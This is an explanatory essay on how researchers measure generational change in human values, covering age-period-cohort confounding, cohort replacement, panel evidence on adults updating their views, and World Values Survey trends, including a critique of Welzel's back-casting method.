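# How far human values have moved across generations, and how that compares with feared AI value errors

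## What is a value, and how can a change in values be measured?

Views of slavery, violence, race, authority, the place of women, sexuality and religion differ today from those of a century or two ago, and in some countries grandparents and grandchildren disagree sharply about them. People also fear that an advanced artificial intelligence (AI) system might pursue something other than what they would want it to pursue. To measure how far values have moved from one generation to the next, and to compare that with the feared errors in AI, we need a definition of a value and a unit for the size of a change.

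### Values, attitudes, norms and behaviour

A value is a lasting standard by which a person judges what is good, right or worth pursuing. Schwartz set out the usual conception in *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, written for the European Social Survey, which has questioned people in some two dozen countries every two years since 2002. In this conception, values are beliefs about desirable goals, are tied to feeling, and hold across situations. Someone who values obedience, for example, values it at work, at school and at home. People also rank their values, and the ranking guides what they do when two values conflict. An attitude is narrower than a value because it is approval or disapproval of one particular thing. A norm is what the members of a group reward or punish in one another, and behaviour is what people actually do.

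Attitudes, perceived norms and behaviour can differ widely, as they did among young married men in Saudi Arabia. *Misperceived Social Norms* (Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2020) reports a 2018 survey of about 1,500 of these men, aged 18 to 35. It found that 82% agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home, 92% underestimated how many of the others agreed, and 4% had a wife who worked outside the home. The values that led the 82% to agree remain unknown. One man may agree because he considers women men's equals, another because he values security highly and his household could use a second wage. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers*, a later study of students at King Saud University in Riyadh, also found that support was underestimated, but it found markedly different patterns when it asked how women's work affects the family.

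Behaviour can also change while attitudes stay roughly the same. In a separate experiment with 500 men in Riyadh, Bursztyn and colleagues told half of them how many men in their session had agreed with the statement. Each man then chose between a gift card and signing his wife up for a job-matching service. Of the informed men, 32% chose the service, compared with 23% of the others. Three to five months later, the informed men's wives were also more likely to have applied for a job outside the home. The researchers did not ask the men's own opinion again, so some may have changed their minds, but most had approved from the start.

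The same gap appears over a longer period. In a national survey from 2010–2011, which Bursztyn and colleagues cite, 79% of Saudi men aged 18 to 35 approved of women working outside the home. Women's labour force participation then rose from about 23% in 2016 to over 34% in 2026, according to Arab News' *Inside Saudi Arabia's female economic revolution* (2026). A historian with only the participation figures might well infer that men changed their views in those years, even though most young men already approved before the rise began.

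Most surveys measure attitudes and infer values from them. Schwartz calls this hazardous, since several values can underlie one attitude. His example is a four-item test that the political scientist Ronald Inglehart devised to sort people into "materialists", who put economic and physical security first, and "post-materialists", who put freedom and self-expression first. Respondents choose among goals for their country, one of which is "fighting rising prices". Researchers who replaced this goal with "creating more jobs" got a substantially different number of materialists. The jobs version yields more materialists when unemployment is high, and the prices version yields more when inflation is high. So polls taken during a recession could appear to show a shift in values when only the economy had changed.

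### Whose views the evidence records

The best evidence on recent change comes from repeated polls, which ask a new sample of people the same question each time. American pollsters began regular national polls in the mid-1930s. The General Social Survey (GSS) has surveyed American adults since 1972, and the World Values Survey (WVS) began in 1981 and has covered more than a hundred countries. Such polls give the average view of a population, but they don't show whether any one person has changed their mind. They also leave some people out. The GSS interviewed only in English until 2006, and it does not cover people in prisons or nursing homes.

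To track how individuals' values change, researchers need a panel, a survey that goes back to the same people. Panels lose those who move away, refuse or die, and few run long enough to cover a generation. A partial substitute is to survey different people each time and compare those born in the same years. Dobewall, Tormos and Vauclair (2017), in *Normative value change across the human life cycle*, did this with successive rounds of the European Social Survey in 26 countries. If each sample fairly represents people born in those years, the averages show how the group's values changed.

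The only evidence from before the 1930s is documents, and each kind leaves something out. A law records what legislators decided, often at a time when most people had no vote. It can pass before the public supports it, or stay in force long after the public has stopped supporting it. People without a vote could often sign petitions, but a petition doesn't record how many people refused to sign, and the number of signatures depends partly on how hard the organisers worked.

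Court and death records are evidence of behaviour. Killings leave a body, so counts of them are more trustworthy than counts of assaults, which depend on victims complaining and magistrates taking them seriously. A rise in prosecutions for wife-beating might mean more beating or less tolerance of it. Printed texts mostly hold the views of people who could write and find a publisher. With these sources, it is easy to mistake a change in who left records for a change in what people thought.

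### Age, period and cohort

Suppose a survey finds that 70-year-olds value obedience in children more than 25-year-olds do. The older group may have come to value it more as they aged, which is an age effect. Or they may have learned to value it in a stricter time and never changed, which is a cohort effect (a cohort is the people born in the same span of years). If the survey is repeated over many years, its results may also show a period effect, in which an event such as a war or a financial crash changes the values of people of every age at once.

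Age, period and cohort effects are hard to separate because a person's age is always the survey year minus the birth year. In a single survey, everyone who is older was also born earlier, so the slope of opinion by age is the age effect minus the cohort effect, as Fosse and Winship (2019) explain in *Analyzing Age-Period-Cohort Data*. In a panel that follows one cohort through life, the birth year is fixed, so the slope is the age effect plus the period effect. Dobewall and colleagues found that differences between European cohorts had produced some of the links between age and values that earlier studies reported.

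One might hope that many cohorts observed over many years would settle the matter. They don't, and the reason is simple algebra. Write approval as

a × age + p × year + c × birth year

so that a, p and c are the three effects. Now add any number v to a and to c, and take v away from p. The prediction changes by v × (age − year + birth year), and the bracket is always zero. Every value of v therefore fits the data equally well.

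Bell (2020), in *Age Period Cohort analysis*, gives an example in which age, period (the year of the interview) and cohort (the year of birth) each have an effect of 1. For someone born in 1960 and interviewed in 2000 at age 40, the total is 40 + 2000 + 1960 = 4000. In a second imaginary world, age and cohort have no effect and the period effect is 2, so the total is 2 × 2000 = 4000. The totals also match for everyone else, because age plus birth year equals the interview year, even though the two worlds have very different social histories.

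A plain regression, the standard statistical method for dividing an outcome among several causes, cannot separate the effects of age, period and cohort. Methods that appear to separate them rely on an assumption, which is sometimes well hidden. *Thinking Clearly About Age, Period, and Cohort Effects* explains that more interviews would not help, because the problem would remain even if researchers observed the whole population.

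Fosse and Winship stress that the problem affects only straight-line trends, so a sudden drop in one year, or a bend in the curve between two cohorts, remains visible. They also recommend setting limits on the effects by stating assumptions openly, which lets anyone who doubts the result see which assumption to dispute. In an invented example, approval rises by 0.5 points a year within each cohort, so a + p = 0.5. At any one date, people born a year later are 0.3 points more approving, so c − a = 0.3. If growing older does not by itself make people more approving, the period effect (p) must be at least 0.5 and the cohort effect (c) at most 0.3. If we also assume that being born later does not make people less approving, the period effect can be at most 0.8.

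This affects how much of a population's movement we credit to lasting differences between cohorts and how much to events that moved everyone at once. Lasting differences change a population through cohort replacement, as older cohorts die and younger ones with other views take their place. The total movement between two dates is the same either way. Fosse and Winship point out that a forecast that extends the straight-line trends is also unaffected, because every combination that fits the data predicts the same future.

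### Putting a size on a change

The simplest way to measure a change in values is in percentage points. If approval goes from 30% to 70%, it has risen by 40 points. Points cannot be used to compare a change on a yes-or-no question with a change on a 1-to-10 scale. For scales, researchers divide the change in the average by the standard deviation (SD), the usual spread of answers around the average. If the average goes from 4 to 6 and the SD is 2.5, the change is 0.8 SD. If the answers follow a bell curve, a rise of 1 SD puts the average person at the later date above about 84% of the people at the earlier one.

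Restrepo Ochoa and Vaisey (2024), in *Opinions on hard-to-discuss topics change more via cohort replacement*, used this unit for 56 WVS questions in eight countries and calculated the SD from the first and last waves pooled. Pooling makes shifts look slightly smaller because the gap between the dates adds to the spread. A shift equal to 1 SD of the answers at one date comes out at about 0.9.

A yes-or-no question doesn't measure how widely opinions vary, so the latent-scale shift has to assume that spread. It assumes that everyone has a place on a continuous scale from strong disapproval to strong approval, that these places form a bell curve, and that anyone above a certain fixed line answers yes. The share of yes answers then gives the distance between the average person and the line in standard deviations (SD). If half say yes, the average person is exactly on the line; if 84% do, the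 average is about 1 SD above it. Statisticians write this distance as z(p), where p is the share who say yes and z is the inverse of the cumulative normal curve. The shift between two dates is z(p2) − z(p1).

| | 30% to 70% | 5% to 45% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Change in percentage points | 40 | 40 |
| z at the first date | −0.524 | −1.645 |
| z at the second date | 0.524 | −0.126 |
| Latent-scale shift | 1.05 SD | 1.52 SD |

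Both changes are 40 points, but the second is nearly 50% larger on the latent scale. When only 5% approve, few people are near the threshold for approving, so the whole distribution has to shift some distance before many of them cross it.

All of this assumes that opinion follows a bell curve, that its spread is the same at both dates, and that the line between yes and no does not move. Any of these assumptions may be wrong. If 40% of a population switches from no to yes and nobody else changes, approval can still rise from 5% to 45%, but the resulting shift of 1.52 SD does not describe any individual's change. The measure is also sensitive at the extremes. A rise from 1% to 5% counts as 0.68 SD and a rise from 48% to 52% as only 0.10 SD, though at 1% a few people who misheard the question could account for much of the difference. It is safest to report the percentages alongside the SD figures.

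### What distorts the record

A small change in a question's wording can look like a change in values. NORC, the research organisation that runs the GSS, tells users to look up the exact text of each question, because the short labels in the data are only a rough guide. The way people are interviewed can also affect the results. The GSS long relied on in-person interviews, but the pandemic forced it to change its methods, and in 2022 and 2024 people could answer in person, online or by phone. NORC warns that differences between 2021, 2022 or 2024 and earlier years may come from the new methods rather than from a change in opinion.

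People also give answers to please the interviewer or to avoid shame. Bursztyn and colleagues tested for this with a list experiment. One group of men saw a list of contentious policies and reported only how many they supported. A second group did the same with a list that also included women working. The difference between the two average counts gives the share who support women working, without any man having to reveal his own view. The list experiment put support at 80%, compared with 82% when men were asked directly, so politeness explains very little in this case. The risk is greater over decades because the polite answer can change, which would shift poll results even if private opinion stayed the same.

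Early polls also had unrepresentative samples. Until the 1950s, American pollsters gave interviewers quotas to fill and otherwise let them choose whom to approach. George Gallup mainly wanted to predict elections, so he sampled groups in proportion to the votes they usually cast. In *Revisiting Public Opinion in the 1930s and 1940s*, Berinsky, Powell and colleagues (2011) compared his December 1940 poll with the census. Women made up 33% of the sample but 50% of adults, African Americans 3% compared with 9%, and Southerners 12% compared with 25%. When the researchers reweighted such polls to match the census, the share of Democrats rose by 4 points on average, while support for compulsory military service barely changed. Changes in opinion over time were nearly identical with or without the weights. This supports using the polls to study trends within the period, but comparisons between 1940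 and today are less reliable because the measured difference includes any effect of the change in sampling.

A poll question also becomes less useful once approval nears 100%, as it has for interracial marriage in the United States. The percentage has almost no room left to rise, and the question no longer distinguishes mild acceptance from warm support.

The choice of questions may be the most serious distortion, and weighting cannot correct it. Pollsters ask about disputed issues and seldom ask whether people should care for their children or whether slavery should return. In the 1930s, they also did not ask about issues that nobody had yet raised. The surviving long series therefore over-represent issues that already divided a society, on which opinions are most likely to change. When Restrepo Ochoa and Vaisey examined a broad set of questions, including mundane ones such as whether imagination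 is a good quality in a child, most of the answers had changed little over periods of up to four decades.

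## Do people change their minds, or do new generations replace old ones?

Cohort replacement can change a population's average view even if nobody changes their mind. The demographer Norman Ryder called this process demographic metabolism in the classic account of it, *The Cohort as a Concept in the Study of Social Change* (1965, reprinted in 1985). He argued that cohorts come to differ because schools change what they teach, young people learn from others their own age, and each cohort lives through different events.

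Ryder thought that individuals have limited flexibility over their lifetimes, so a society depends on newcomers for change. He wrote that a society of immortals would resemble "a stagnant pond" (quoted in Lutz 2012, *Demographic Metabolism*). He added that turnover makes change possible but does not guarantee improvement. Lutz (2025), in *Three Demographic Theories with Predictive Power*, calls Ryder's view deterministic and rather extreme. In later demographic models, people can also change during their lives, and researchers have to measure how much they do.

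### Settled dispositions and active updating

Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, set out two models of what happens when someone answers the same question year after year. Their example is whether a working mother can have as warm a relationship with her children as a mother who doesn't work. In the settled dispositions model, people form a view by early adulthood and then keep it:

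answer now = settled view + passing influence

The passing influence could be a news story, a mood or a misheard question, and it has gone by the next interview. In the active updating model, adults keep revising:

answer now = previous answer + new influence

Here the influence carries over into the starting point for the next answer, so its effect lasts. Someone who approves more of mothers working after meeting several who do will keep that view until something else changes it.

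A settled view can be weakly held. The settled model also fits a person who has barely thought about the question and whose answers vary around the same average for years.

### How fast replacement can move a population

Suppose adult life runs from 18 to 78, all cohorts are the same size and nobody migrates. One-sixtieth of adults, about 1.7%, die each year, and the same number of 18-year-olds take their place. If nobody changes their mind, the yearly change in approval is

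turnover × (approval among those entering − approval among those leaving)

If 70% of the entering cohort approve and 40% of the leaving cohort did, the 30-point gap raises overall approval by half a point a year.

| Gap between entering and leaving cohorts | Change over 10 years | Change over 40 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 points | 1.7 points | 6.7 points |
| 30 points | 5 points | 20 points |
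| 60 points | 10 points | 40 points |
| 100 points | 16.7 points | 66.7 points |

The figures assume that the gap stays the same. The bottom row is the most that generational replacement alone could produce, because it requires everyone who enters the adult population to approve and everyone who leaves it to have disapproved. So if approval rises by 25 points in a decade, some adults must have changed their minds. Slower changes are much weaker evidence of this, because either replacement or changed minds could produce them.

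Longer lives slow replacement. If adults lived to 98 instead of 78, replacement would move approval by 15 points over 40 years instead of 20 points, given the same 30-point gap. Ryder's pond is the extreme case, with no turnover.

### What happens when researchers follow the same adults

To see which model fits better, Kiley and Vaisey used 183 questions from three GSS panels. Each panel interviewed the same American adults three times over four years, and together they covered 2006 to 2014. If people update, their second answer should predict their third better than their first answer does, because it is more recent. If their views are settled, the two earlier answers are equally informative and the best guess is based on their average. The researchers therefore estimated

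expected third answer = α + β × [φ × second answer + (1 − φ) × first answer]

where α is a constant and β measures how well the earlier answers predict the third. A φ of 0.5 means settled views, and values closer to 1 are evidence of updating.

Most estimates of φ fell between 0.5 and 0.6. For 75 questions, about 40% of the total, there was no evidence of updating. Answers changed more than most on whether a woman should be able to get a legal abortion after a rape. Of the 2,259 people who answered that question three times, 257 switched between the first and second interviews. If all the switches were temporary, about half of the switchers, or 129, should have repeated their second answer at the third interview, but 147 did. Kiley and Vaisey count the extra 18 people, less than 1% of the sample, as evidence of lasting change. That is probably too low, because some lasting switchers would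 already be among the 129. If everyone who truly changed kept the new answer, the total is still only about 37 people, or 1.6%.

Age made a clear difference on only 22 questions. On most of these, people aged 30 or under updated more, and on some, such as whether they were liberal or conservative, people over 30 showed no sign of updating. But the older group updated more on eight of the 22, including whether ageing parents should live with their children, which many people may not have to think about until middle age.

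An important weakness of this test is that it can miss value change shared by all adults. If every adult moved by the same amount in the same direction, the constant α would absorb the movement and φ would stay at 0.5, as Kiley and Vaisey acknowledge. Their results are therefore good evidence that adults seldom change position relative to one another, but weaker evidence that adults as a whole did not move. For instance, they attribute the recent shift on legalising marijuana mainly to generational replacement, but their test would give much the same result if everyone had moved at once.

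A follow-up paper, *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data* (Vaisey and Kiley, 2021), partly deals with this. It used the same questions but analysed each panel separately, which gave 536 sets of answers, and it compared how well each model fitted all three answers instead of only the third. A settled model fitted better in 71% of cases and an updating model in 16%, with the rest inconclusive. The settled model fitted better in all three panels for 69 questions. The updating model did so for only three, which were about reading a newspaper, having a gun at home and going to bars. These are closer to habits or possessions than to values.

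Vaisey and Kiley then tried a stricter model, in which each person has a fixed view and the population average also stays constant. It fitted acceptably in 83% of cases. That makes a large shared shift over the four years unlikely on most questions, but a slow drift among adults could easily go unnoticed in that time and still add up over forty years.

### Small changes over longer periods

Lersch (2023), in *Change in personal culture over the life course*, looked for slow drift in 428 measures of attitudes, values and habits from six panel surveys in Australia, Britain, Germany, Switzerland and the United States, some running for as long as 36 years. In Lersch's model, each person has a starting point and may move from it along a straight line, with yearly fluctuations around that line. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* (Edelmann, Kiley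 and colleagues) reports that this model fitted best for 297 of the measures and the settled model for 112. The version of active updating that Kiley and Vaisey had tested fitted best for none.

So adults do change in lasting ways on most subjects, but only by about 0.07 SD on average over ten years. This is less trivial than it looks, because with one-sixtieth of adults replaced each year, the entering and leaving cohorts would have to differ by 0.42 SD to move the population average as far over the same period. The comparison overstates the effect of adult change, though, because it assumes that everyone moves in the same direction. If half of adults become stricter and half more permissive, the average can stay the same even though everyone has changed.

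Edelmann and colleagues argue that the dispute had focused too much on whether adults change and too little on how much. They combined 609 questions from seven panels and set aside temporary fluctuations in people's answers. For the typical question, change during the panel accounted for 9.4% of the remaining variation, and differences already present when the panel began accounted for the rest. Change never accounted for more than 26%. Its share was very low for religious identification, views of gender roles and support for civil liberties, and higher for questions such as confidence in particular leaders, where what people were judging had itself changed.

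The 9.4% figure concerns why adults differ from each other, which is what Edelmann and colleagues wanted to explain. It can't be used to divide a trend between replacement and people changing their minds, so it doesn't imply that replacement causes about 90% of value change. If every member of a long panel moved steadily in the same direction, by a total of 1 SD of the lasting differences between them, public opinion would shift enormously. Yet that movement would make up only one-thirteenth of the lasting variation, or about 8%, because people would still differ from one another as much as before.

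Stable differences between people also don't prove that those differences came from childhood. *Reinforcement generates systematic differences without heterogeneity* (Gelastopoulos, Sage and van de Rijt, 2025) illustrates this with urns that each start with one red and one black ball. Someone repeatedly draws a ball at random from each urn and puts it back with another of the same colour. Some urns end up mostly red and others mostly black, and each then keeps roughly the same mix. The sequences of colours drawn are statistically the same as those from urns that had different fixed mixes from the start.

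The researchers proved that another model fits panel data as well as the settled dispositions model does, however many interviews there are. In this second model, people start with no differences in outlook, and each new answer depends on the average of all their earlier ones plus a new influence. This undermines the claim that people's views were fixed in youth, but it makes less difference to forecasts, because older people's views become hard to shift in the second model too. As answers accumulate, each new one counts for less in the average.

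### When whole cohorts move

Inglehart explained the rise of post-materialism mainly by generational replacement. Cohorts that grew up in greater security, and so put more weight on freedom and self-expression, gradually replaced those that had not. Raül Tormos, in *Postmaterialist Values and Adult Political Learning*, checked this against a longer run of Western European surveys and found significant change within each generation. Inglehart had treated such changes as minor and short-term, but Tormos found a systematic trend, which he linked to Europe's growing prosperity. He concluded that researchers had neglected how much adults learn.

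This is evidence of the common movement that a test of φ can miss, so the GSS panels do not refute it. A better objection is that Inglehart's test yields fewer materialists when inflation is low, so a long fall in inflation could produce some of the trend within cohorts without any change in what people value most.

The other possible reply is that changes within cohorts are real but don't last. *Measuring the Dynamics of Cultural Values and their Role in Human Development* (Ruck, 2019) supports this with data from the World Values Survey and its European counterpart, which together covered 109 countries. Ruck reduced the survey questions to nine broad factors, such as religiosity and confidence in institutions, and grouped people by decade of birth and survey period. He measured generational change by the differences between birth groups, and what he calls opinion change by the shifts shared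 by all the groups.

Generational change was steady and persistent, while opinions swung quickly, with swings lasting about five years or less. Opinion change accounted for most of the movement in the short run and generational change for most of it in the long run. Ruck's explanation is that adults tighten their norms when they feel threatened and relax them when the threat passes, whereas the conditions children grow up in shape their values. Parents also pass on older values, which keeps the change between generations gradual.

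Ruck had to assume that age itself has little effect, because the surveys cannot separate the effects of age, period and cohort without an assumption of that kind. He defends it with the example of Spain, where the old are far more religious than the young. If ageing had caused the difference, a typical 20-year-old Spaniard, now about as religious as someone from the Netherlands, would be closer to someone from Bahrain by the age of 100. Spain's rapid modernisation is a more believable explanation. The finding that opinion change is transient is less secure over long periods, because the surveys Ruck used cover only about 25 years. If prosperity rises for fifty years and adults keep responding to it, their response will last for fifty years too. Tormos and Ruck could then both be right about the periods they studied, and only a long fall in prosperity would show whether the adults had really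 changed.

### Speed and durability

If people mostly keep their views, a society's values change slowly but predictably. Lutz gives the example of schooling, which people rarely add to after 25. In Singapore in 1950, most women over 35 had never been to school. By 1985 nearly all young people had a secondary education while many of their elders could not read, and by 2020 most of the unschooled had died. Anyone who knew each cohort's schooling in 1985 could have forecast most of the change by 2020. Values are less fixed than schooling, but the same reasoning applies to the extent that people keep them.

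Replacement also keeps shifting opinion after new cohorts stop changing. In the population with a 30-point gap, each cohort is half a point more approving than the one born a year earlier. If new cohorts were no more approving than today's 18-year-olds, approval would still rise by nearly 5 points over the next ten years and by 13 over forty, because the people who die would still be less approving than those who replace them. A reversal among the young would take just as long to spread through the population.

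Active updating has no such speed limit. A society could change its mind in a few years, and change it back as quickly if new influences pushed the other way. The models also differ on whether a sudden jump in the polls should last. If adults have updated their views, the jump should last until something else changes them, but it should fade if adults have settled views that they return to.

The evidence suggests that values usually change slowly, with some drift among adults and, occasionally, an issue on which many adults update. The main exception in the GSS panels was gay rights, where all six questions showed updating. Kiley and Vaisey point to the intense public attention in those years, when leading Democrats, including President Obama, endorsed same-sex marriage and some Republicans followed. They add that most issues never attract enough attention to shift opinions, and that because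 public attention is limited, opinions can shift this way on only a few issues at a time.

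## How far have values moved in the World Values Survey since 1981?

If people mostly keep the values they form in youth, a single survey of young and old can be used to forecast how values will change as the young replace the old. Ronald Inglehart, who devised the test that sorts people into materialists and post-materialists, made such a forecast in 1971. The World Values Survey (WVS) began in 1981, and its results show how far values have moved since then in Western Europe and elsewhere.

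### The 1971 prediction

In *The Silent Revolution in Europe* (1971), Inglehart argued that people attend first to their most pressing unmet need, an idea he later called the scarcity hypothesis. A man lost in a desert thinks of little but water. Once he has it he worries about food, and once he is well fed he may want economic security and then status. Western Europeans born after 1945 had known only rising prosperity, so Inglehart expected them to take security for granted and to care more about free speech and political participation. He also expected them to keep these priorities, much as a miser who grew up poor keeps saving after he becomes rich. He later called the idea that early priorities persist the socialisation hypothesis.

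In early 1970, pollsters asked about 10,000 people in Britain, West Germany, France, Italy, Belgium and the Netherlands to choose two of four goals: keeping order, fighting rising prices, protecting free speech, and giving people more say in political decisions. People who chose the first two counted as materialists and people who chose the last two as post-materialists. In Italy, 54% of those aged 65 or over were materialists, compared with 18% of those aged 16 to 24. In the Netherlands, the figures were 44% and 20%. The wider gap in Italy fits Inglehart's prediction that generations would differ most in Italy and Germany, where economies had changed fastest since the war.

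*Changing Values among Western Publics from 1970 to 2006* (Inglehart, 2008) followed the cohorts in the same six countries for 35 years to see whether the young of 1970 became materialists as they aged. Most cohorts ended slightly more post-materialist than they had begun. Bad economic conditions, especially inflation, pushed every cohort towards materialism for a while, but the cohorts recovered. In the early 1970s, materialists outnumbered post-materialists by four to one in these countries. By 2006 there were slightly more post-materialists. In the United States, materialists went from outnumbering post-materialists three to one to being outnumbered two to one.

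Inglehart's forecast came true, but by 2006 the shift in Western Europe had nearly stopped, because the youngest cohorts were no more post-materialist than those born just after the war. Inglehart attributed this to stagnant incomes, welfare cuts and youth unemployment, which had left young people feeling less secure. The slowdown fits his theory better than the idea that each generation is freer in outlook than the last, although he offered this explanation only after the fact. *Between Past and Present* (Mockaitis, Kumpikaitė-Valiūnienė and colleagues, 2025) found that Lithuania's youngest cohort, which grew up after Soviet rule, even became more conservative between 2010 and 2020.

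### The two axes of the cultural map

Post-materialism turned out to be part of a broader pattern of values. Inglehart and Wayne Baker took each country's average answers to many WVS questions and looked for groups of answers that rise and fall together from country to country. The two groups that accounted for more of the differences than any others became the axes of a map of the countries.

The first axis runs from traditional to secular-rational values. Countries at the traditional end put more weight on religion, respect for authority and national pride, and are less tolerant of abortion and divorce. The second axis runs from survival to self-expression values. Its questions include whether men make better political leaders than women, whether men have more right to a job than women when jobs are scarce, whether homosexuality is ever justifiable, and whether the respondent has signed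 or would sign a petition.

Inglehart's list for the second axis also includes answers that are not values, such as how happy people are, how they rate their own health and whether they have recycled something to protect the environment. Happiness correlates with the axis about as strongly as the view that homosexuality is never justifiable (0.79 and 0.78). A country could therefore move somewhat towards self-expression because its people became healthier and happier, even if their standards of right and wrong did not change.

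Single questions are easier to interpret. In 1990, 34% of people in Britain, France, West Germany, Italy and the Netherlands agreed that men have more right to a job than women when jobs are scarce. By 2006, 20% did. The share who said homosexuality is never justifiable fell from 44% in 1981 to 21% in 2006.

Replacement could explain most of that second fall. In 1981, 75% of people aged 65 or over held this view, compared with 34% of those aged 18 to 24. If one-sixtieth of adults die each year, and the gap between those leaving the adult population and those entering it stays at 41 points, replacement lowers the overall figure by about 17 points in 25 years. The actual fall was 23 points, so some adults probably changed their minds as well.

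### Most answers barely moved

Restrepo Ochoa and Vaisey compared answers to 56 WVS questions in Argentina, Australia, Canada, Japan, Mexico, South Africa, Sweden and the United States, the eight countries with the longest and most complete records. The questions ranged from whether euthanasia is justifiable to how much confidence people have in the courts. Most answers moved little between the first and last waves, and they moved least in Mexico and South Africa. Few questions shifted by more than 0.8 standard deviations (SD), the threshold the researchers used to single out large changes. Only the justifiability of homosexuality showed large change consistently across the countries.

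The other large changes differed from place to place, and some had little to do with values. Confidence in the courts changed in Argentina around the time judges tried the leaders of the former military dictatorship. Confidence in the armed forces changed in Japan as the government restructured them. In both cases, people were judging an institution that had changed.

To see how each change came about, Restrepo Ochoa and Vaisey compared two statistical models. The first predicts a person's answer from birth cohort alone. The second also uses the survey year, and lets each cohort move along its own straight line. Their ratio τ (the Greek letter tau) is

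τ = variance explained by cohort alone ÷ variance explained by cohort and year together

τ is close to 1 if people's values don't change after youth, because the survey year then adds nothing, and close to 0 if all cohorts start out alike and then move together. Restrepo Ochoa and Vaisey found that τ was mostly high for attitudes to homosexuality and, in some countries, to abortion, divorce and euthanasia. It was low mainly for confidence in institutions and for child-rearing.

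They suspected that people rarely revise opinions they find hard to talk about, so they asked 802 people online across the eight countries how difficult most of their compatriots would find it to discuss each question. Topics rated harder to discuss had not clearly changed more or less than others, but they tended to have a higher τ. Perhaps such beliefs are central to how people see the world, or perhaps people who avoid a subject never learn that others have changed their minds about it. The survey cannot distinguish between these explanations.

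τ can be much higher than the share of a trend that replacement caused. In an imaginary country, for example, adults' ages might be spread evenly over 60 years and the surveys evenly over 40. Approval is one unit higher for each later birth year, and it also rises by one unit a year within every cohort. Replacement and adults changing their views each cause exactly half of the country's movement, but τ is 0.89. This is partly because people born decades apart differ a lot, and those differences count in both models. Later surveys also contain more people born later, so the cohort model picks up part of the movement over time.

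For homosexuality in the United States, τ was about 0.67. In the imaginary country, τ has that value when approval rises three times as fast within cohorts as it does from one birth year to the next, so three-quarters of the movement comes from adults changing their views. Real surveys are less tidy, so this fraction is only a rough guide. But it fits the American panels, in which adults updated their views mainly on gay rights. Restrepo Ochoa and Vaisey also say that change within cohorts mattered considerably in the United States, and that in Sweden it contributed roughly as much as differences between cohorts.

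### Countries have moved apart

Those eight countries don't include China, India, or any Muslim-majority country. Between 1981 and 2022, the WVS interviewed 406,185 people in the 76 countries it has surveyed at least twice. Forty questions about values appeared in all seven waves. A simple way to check whether countries are becoming more alike is to put every answer on a scale from 0 to 1, take each country's average, and measure how spread out the averages are in each wave.

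The spread of country averages grew for 27 of the 40 questions. It grew most for the questions about whether homosexuality, euthanasia, divorce, prostitution, suicide and abortion are justifiable, and about the importance of obedience in children. Between the first and last waves, the standard deviation of the country averages rose by 141% for homosexuality, 94% for prostitution and 61% for euthanasia.

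Averages on these seven questions moved towards tolerance and personal choice in Europe, the Americas and Oceania, but stayed about the same in Asia and Africa as a whole. For example, when the WVS first asked Australians about divorce, their average was 0.45, slightly towards the "never justifiable" end. Their latest average is 0.74. Pakistan's average went from 0.10 to 0.15.

The 141% probably exaggerates the divergence. The first wave covered only a handful of countries, and later waves added a wider range. Also, when nearly everyone everywhere condemns something, country averages are close together, so some divergence was bound to appear once approval started to rise anywhere. A fairer test, using the 33 countries surveyed in the 1990s, the 2000s and the 2010s, still shows divergence, but most of it came early. On average, these countries were further from the world's midpoint in the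 2000s than in the 1990s, but no further in the 2010s.

It also complicates Inglehart's explanation. Canada and Hong Kong both had an income of about $25,000 per person in 2000 and about $50,000 in 2020. Canada's average on the justifiability of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74, and Hong Kong's from 0.29 to 0.44. Both became more accepting as they grew richer, as Inglehart would expect, but the gap between them widened by half. He could reply that values depend on security in childhood, and that many adults in Hong Kong had grown up much poorer than Canadians of the same age. If that fully explains the gap, it should narrow as those cohorts die. But region and religion seem to matter too. Over the same four decades, geographic closeness became a better predictor of similar values, and countries with similar religions had similar values even after allowing for wealth.

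### Did emancipative values rise outside the West?

Christian Welzel, a political scientist and former president of the WVS Association, sees a rise almost everywhere. He measures what he calls emancipative values with an index that runs from 0 to 1 and combines twelve items in four groups of three:

- whether abortion, divorce and homosexuality are justifiable;
- whether men should come before women in jobs, politics and university education;
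- whether children should learn independence and imagination, and whether they should learn obedience;
- how much priority people give to free speech and to having a say at work, in their communities and in government.

The WVS has no data from before 1981, and many countries joined much later. To fill the gap, Welzel (2021), in *Why the Future Is Democratic*, estimated past values from the answers of people of different ages in a recent survey. He assumed that people's values settle by age 35 and that 35-year-olds are close to their country's average. Swedes born in 1960 were 35 in 1995, so he used their average score in a 2010 survey to estimate the average for all of Sweden in 1995. He used the scores of older Swedes in the same survey to estimate earlier years.

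This would make the past look too emancipative if cohorts had themselves shifted since they were 35. Welzel therefore subtracted 0.002 for every year that he went back. He made the subtraction smaller for low scores, on the grounds that a country with a low score today cannot have risen much. The full calculation is

estimate for the year they were 35 = score now − 0.002 × (age now − 35) × (score now ÷ 0.60)

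where 0.60 is the Western average. With this method, Welzel, Kruse and Brunkert (2022), in *Why the Future Is (Still) Democratic*, found that emancipative values had risen between 1960 and 2019 in all ten of the culture zones into which they divide the world, though at different speeds.

*Why the Future Cannot Be Predicted* (Foa et al., 2022) examines surveys from 29 countries that the monitoring organisation Freedom House rated "partly free" or "not free" in 1995. Each country had surveys at least 15 years apart. Between the first survey after 1990 and the latest, the average score in these countries went from 0.35 to 0.36. It clearly rose in countries that were already democracies in 1995.

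The 29-country average combines higher scores in 19 countries, lower scores in eight and no change in two. Colombia gained 0.14, Brazil 0.09 and Vietnam 0.07, while Bangladesh and Kyrgyzstan each lost 0.09. Most of the other changes were tiny.

An invented country shows how the same surveys can yield both a long rise and almost no change. People there become less emancipative as they age, but the score at each age never changes. In every survey, 35-year-olds score 0.37, 55-year-olds 0.33 and 75-year-olds 0.29. Applying Welzel's method to a 2020 survey of this country gives the following results.

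| Age in 2020 | Score in 2020 | Year they were 35 | Subtraction | Estimate for the country in that year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 35 | 0.37 | 2020 | 0 | 0.37 |
| 55 | 0.33 | 2000 | 0.02 | 0.31 |
| 75 | 0.29 | 1980 | 0.04 | 0.25 |

The estimates rise by 0.12 in forty years, although the true score stays the same. Two-thirds of the false rise comes from treating an age effect as a cohort effect, and the remaining third comes from the subtraction. If young and old people all scored 0.35, the subtraction alone would still create a rise of nearly 0.05.

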